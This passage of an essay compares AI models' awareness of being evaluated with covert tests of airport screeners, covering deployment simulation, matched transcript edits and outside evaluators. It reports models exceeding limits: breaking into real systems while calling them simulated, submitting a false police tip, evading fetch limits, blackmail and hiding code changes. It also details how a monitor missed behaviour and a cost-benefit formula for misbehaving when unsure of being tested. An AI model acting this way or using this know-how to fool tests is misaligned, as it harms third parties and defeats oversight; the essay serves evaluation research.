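The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the real conversations all came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so the copy could tell a programming test from a chat about something like dinner partly by its subject. When Li and colleagues used real coding conversations, models mistook about half of them for evaluations.

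A model may also be able to recognise a test but not think about being tested. The copy identified nearly every mathematics problem as part of an evaluation, but GPT-5.2 thought about oversight in only 1.5% of them. It did so in most of the scheming tests, where a model has more reason to consider whether it is being watched. Such thoughts can quickly become more common during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on tests of OpenAI models, reports that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% early in one large training run to 20.6% late in it.

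Whether recognising a test changes behaviour depends on the model. The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found some effect, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally became more compliant when it suspected a test. Anthropic added that it did not think this awareness was hiding important problems. The company has an interest in saying so, but it also had evidence from tools that read the model's internal state and from the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. For Claude Sonnet 5, it called the effects "modest". Because the effect varies between models, a correction worked out for one may be wrong for another.

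A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

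Anthropic later rebuilt the exercise as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, its output described the environment, or the people it met there, as fake. Screeners search more carefully when they recognise a tester, but a model that treats its environment as a simulation may do things it would otherwise refuse.

The earlier formula for the error of a test, (*r* − *f*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀), covers this case if *d* stands for the rate of good conduct instead of detection. Suppose a model behaves well 60% of the time when it thinks the situation is artificial and 95% of the time when it doesn't. It recognises every test (*r* = 1) and mistakes a tenth of real situations for tests (*f* = 0.1). The error is 0.9 × −35, or about −32 points, so the test makes the model look much worse than it is in ordinary use. But the model is more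 likely to do harm in the real situations that it mistakes for tests, because it behaves well in only 60% of them.

It is also uncertain whether better disguise would reveal much of what developers now miss. In external testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's own audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The Institute's test was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and any model familiar with cybersecurity would recognise it as an exercise, so better disguise doesn't explain the result. The test was probably revealing because it involved the open internet and a task unlike the ones in Anthropic's audits.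 An independent tester can therefore find something new even when the tested party knows that it is being tested.

### How models differ from screeners

Screeners get tired over a shift, and one who fails a covert test can't perform that screening function again until she is retrained. A model doesn't tire, so the strain of being careful, which is central to the effort rule for screeners, probably matters less. Its closest equivalent to the fear of retraining is whatever habit its training has reinforced, such as pleasing a grader.

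An AI model also has no colleagues to warn it in the usual sense, but AI agents can leave each other messages. Anthropic included such messages in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The tested model could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models in the test attacked, but a version trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The notes seem to have made a difference only for a model already inclined to use them.

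Training data are a more serious source of forewarning. Anthropic came to believe that internet text about evil, self-interested AI had led Claude to choose blackmail in its tests, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. An airport tip reaches only one shift on one morning, but what a model learns in training is present in every copy for as long as that version is in use.

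Copying also lets testers restart a model from the same moment to check whether it behaved well by chance, which TSA can't do with a screener. One of the models in the September incidents, an internal research model, realised that its target was real and stopped its attack at once. When Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the other runs, so the first run alone would have given too favourable an impression.

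But many runs of one scenario are less informative than they look. TSA's 12,000 field tests in a year involved many different screeners, so a screener who recognised a test suitcase spoiled only her own test. A model that has learned to recognise a scenario may do so in all of 10,000 runs, and the narrow confidence interval around the result won't account for that.

Researchers can also look inside a model, though so far this has helped less than hoped. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried on their specially trained model were modestly accurate at best.

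The greatest difference between screeners and models is that recognising a test can change which aim a model acts on. A screener is trying to find the bomb whether or not she suspects a test, and suspicion makes her try harder, so her failures are easy to interpret even when the test is announced. A model that recognises a test may serve the grader instead of the user, or pursue its task without regard to the people affected because it has decided that they don't exist. It may therefore behave well only for the grader, or behave badly because it is treating the test as a game.

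### Matched comparisons

TSA's matched comparison of field and headquarters teams was weaker because the two teams packed different bags. AI researchers can avoid that problem by changing a few lines of a transcript and nothing else, as Anthropic did with the September incidents.

Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

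These results contradict what Anthropic first believed. In July the company took Mythos 5's remarks about a simulation largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. But if the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, strong evidence that the system was real should have stopped it. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. To support this, the company showed each output from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system.

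This method is cheaper than flying testers to 120 airports. Its main drawbacks are the time it takes researchers and the risk that an edit makes the transcript odd enough to become a cue itself. It also requires complete transcripts and the ability to restart the model from the middle of them, which outsiders often don't have.

### New scenarios and retired ones

Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on the blackmail suite, which resembles Inspection's rule of discarding results from screeners who had already seen the same item. Withholding a bad measurement is honest, but it leaves a gap in the evaluation until someone writes a better test.

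Anthropic has since published new case studies of models working against their users' instructions, including agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. By then the company had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, and Gulf News reports its claim that newer models no longer show the behaviour at all. These reports are compatible, because a model can stop blackmailing people and still work against its users in other ways, such as hiding a code change.

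Testers can take some new scenarios from real incidents. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's use inside the company and turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. Such scenarios are realistic because they have already happened, but they cover only known kinds of failure. Anthropic admits that before the summer of 2026 it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. It has now added one and expects that other gaps remain.

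Changing the scenarios also means that scores can't be compared over time, as happened at the airports. A developer that wants to both find weaknesses and track progress needs two sets of tests, one that changes and one that stays fixed and secret. The fixed set gradually becomes less reliable, because each use risks putting it into a model's training data.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic has asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the September incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This is better access than the Inspector General's auditors had at one point, when they had to rely on extracts from a TSA database. But Anthropic chose its investigator, and the first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although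 Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

Outside testing can also introduce new dangers. The same outside partner had built all the exercises in which the September incidents occurred, and the error that left the internet open was in that partner's environment. A misconfigured network can expose strangers to an attack, which is more serious than the single spoiled test that results when an airport contractor packs a suitcase badly. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

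### Repair that lasts beyond the test

Training a model on a failed test until it passes is the quickest fix, but also the least trustworthy. According to the talk on OpenAI's models, some of o3's alignment training at least doubled its awareness of being evaluated. A model that misbehaves less after such training may just be better at recognizing when it is being tested.

Anthropic tried to distinguish a general improvement from a narrow one. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a copy on a wider range of "alignment environments". In one type, an obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic then ran the models through 12 scenarios kept out of training and scored how far they reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the midway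 version, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy with the extra training.

This is encouraging, since the extra environments didn't simply teach the answers to the 12 scenarios. But the scenarios were simulations, so a model could also have scored well by learning to be careful whenever it suspected a test. Developers should also check how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that improving its model on evaluations derived from incidents led to safer behaviour once people were using it, although it changed its monitoring at around the same time, which makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement.

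Fixing problems can also conflict with what customers want. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 both with and without early versions of some alignment environments. Employees found the model trained without them much more usable, and its alignment scores were slightly worse but within the usual variation, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake. An airport manager who skips retraining to keep the queue moving faces a similar choice.

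### Tests made from real conversations

Starting with ordinary use may be the best way to make a test look like ordinary use. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2025 when it graded GPT-5 on a "production benchmark" of long conversations that it had deliberately made harder than its standard test. Its "Challenging Prompts" evaluations likewise use real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Like a red team's failure rate, the results are a poor measure of how often failures happen in general.

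Williams and colleagues instead wanted to forecast ordinary conduct before a model's release. They call their method deployment simulation:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, after software has removed identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and another model counts the known kinds.
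5. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

When asked, the copy of GPT-5.2 called simulated and real conversations evaluations at about the same rate, 5.1% and 5.4%. It called at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests evaluations. Metagaming appeared in 0.076% of the simulated conversations and 0.12% of the real ones.

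In the formula, *r* is now almost equal to *f*. Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 95% of the time when it doesn't. If the copy's answers are a fair guide to what the model suspects, a traditional test would overstate how often the model behaves well by about 3.8 percentage points, while the error for a simulated deployment would be about 0.01 points.

That comparison is slightly too favourable, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. When developers test a new model, the earlier replies in each conversation come from its predecessor. If the new model notices that their style differs from its own, it has a cue that it is being tested.

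The forecasts were useful but uneven. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which they may be able to fix.

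The results also do not show that lower recognition improved the forecasts. The improvement could have come entirely from using a random sample of real conversations, which is more representative than a set of difficult prompts. The airport comparison avoids this particular problem because the field and headquarters teams ran the same scenarios.

#### Privacy and access

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations from business accounts or outside software that connects to its models, and any conversation with an attached file. This protects users, but the results describe only the remaining traffic. A model may behave differently with a company's confidential financial records than with a student's essay.

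Outsiders can't do this, because only the developer has the conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses public conversations as a substitute. The main public collection, WildChat, dates from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made with it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, which is modestly better than chance. An independent evaluator could use WildChat to catch a very misleading claim by a developer, but probably not a slightly flattering one.

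#### Simulated tools

A conversation is easy to replay because it consists of text. An agent that edits files and calls other programs needs files and programs to act on, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the response to each action. They tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

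At first, a judge model that saw a real and a simulated version side by side picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% that guessing would produce.

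But the judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might notice something that neither could. Long tasks also give it more chances. If each simulated response had a 1% chance of revealing the simulation, a task with 200 of them would reveal it 87% of the time.

#### Rare dangers

Random samples contain very few dangerous situations. Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one conversation out of 10 million. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten every day.

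Testers can partly get around this by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If one kind of risky conversation makes up 0.1% of real traffic and the model fails in 2% of them, those failures occur in 0.002% of all conversations, however many risky ones the testers sampled. This works only for risks that have already appeared in somebody's conversations. When a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, the old conversations may contain no opportunity to do it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

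### When a test reaches real people

A tester who wants the most realistic website can use a real one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, shows why that is risky. The report describes four kinds of unintended action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
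- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and less serious than that of the cybersecurity incidents.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which on 18 July was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form and indicated that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody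 had forwarded it to investigators.

Little harm came of this, partly by luck. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time and given a family false hope. The problem was also easy to foresee, since a model told to carry out tasks on random web pages would sooner or later find a form with real consequences.

Airport testers work on real checkpoints too, but they carry a mock bomb and the police know about the test. A website's owner has usually not agreed to take part, and testers can't notify the owners of randomly chosen pages in advance. The nearest equivalent of a mock bomb would be a form that looks real but sends its contents nowhere.

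*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models open internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Both decisions are sensible, because a tester's wish for realism doesn't justify sending false information to the police, but they make the tests easier to recognise. A saved copy of a website has old dates and dead links, and a model that can never reach the real internet in a test could take a working connection as a sign of real use.

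A model could also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that models may lean towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulated. Removing real websites from testing and training may strengthen this assumption, which was behind the Mythos 5 incident. Monitors that stop a run when the model reaches somewhere it shouldn't may eventually let testers restore some live access, but they would have to work very well. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's own remarks about a simulation. When Anthropic hid those remarks, the share of actions that the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

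### Leaving the model unsure

Some researchers would accept that models suspect tests and would try to make them equally suspicious of real situations. Igor Ivanov, who has written evaluations intended to be indistinguishable from ordinary use, calls suspicion during deployment an acceptable by-product. He wants models to be unable to tell tests from deployment.

Even rare covert tests can keep an airport screener careful if she can't tell when she is being tested, and airports have relied on this for decades. A model also has to recognise tests extremely reliably before it can exploit that ability, a point *Deployment Awareness* raises when it considers a model that recognises most evaluations but not all. If a model recognises 99% of 1,000 tests, it misses ten. If it has an independent 50% chance of misbehaving in each of those ten, the chance that it misbehaves in none of them is about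 one in a thousand.

Uncertainty restrains a model less when it has a lot to gain. Let *p* be the chance that it is in a test, *G* what it would gain by misbehaving in reality and *L* what it would lose if testers caught it. A model that calculated in this way would misbehave when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

If *G* and *L* are equal, a 50% chance of a test is enough to restrain the model. If *G* is 99 times as large as *L*, the chance has to be at least 99%. Rare tests work on screeners because a careful look takes them only half a minute, but a model with an opportunity to escape its developers' control might have much more at stake.

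Such an opportunity would also never look like ordinary conversations, so testers can't hide a staged one among them. They could instead stage such opportunities so often that a model would take a real one for a test. If there were 10,000 tests for every real opportunity, and nothing distinguished them, a model in the real situation should be 99.99% sure that it was in a test. But if the real situation had a feature that appeared in only one test in 10,000, such as a security certificate that is hard to forge, the model's estimate would fall to 50%.

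If a model could never tell whether it was being tested, testers would see how it really behaves, but that behavior could still be terrible. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would be safer if it always suspected one, but a model like Mythos 5, which did harm while insisting that nothing was real, would be more dangerous. Developers would therefore need to train a model to act as if other people might be affected, whether or not it believes they exist, before leaving it unsure whether it is being tested.

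Testers can keep a model unsure whether it is being tested without lying to it. They could tell it truthfully that some of its tasks will be unannounced tests, which is roughly what screeners know. Many evaluations go further and tell the model something false, such as that it works for a company that doesn't exist. People who think models may have interests of their own could object to this deception for the model's sake. Others may see nothing wrong with it, since a fictional company in a test seems no worse than an airport tester's cover story.

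On either view, testers have a practical reason to be honest. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, telling a model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated signs that it thought it was. Testers could disguise their tests by telling models the same thing, and this might work for a while. But models trained on accounts of those tests could learn that the statement is often false. They would then be less likely to believe an operator who told them that they were attacking a real company and must stop.
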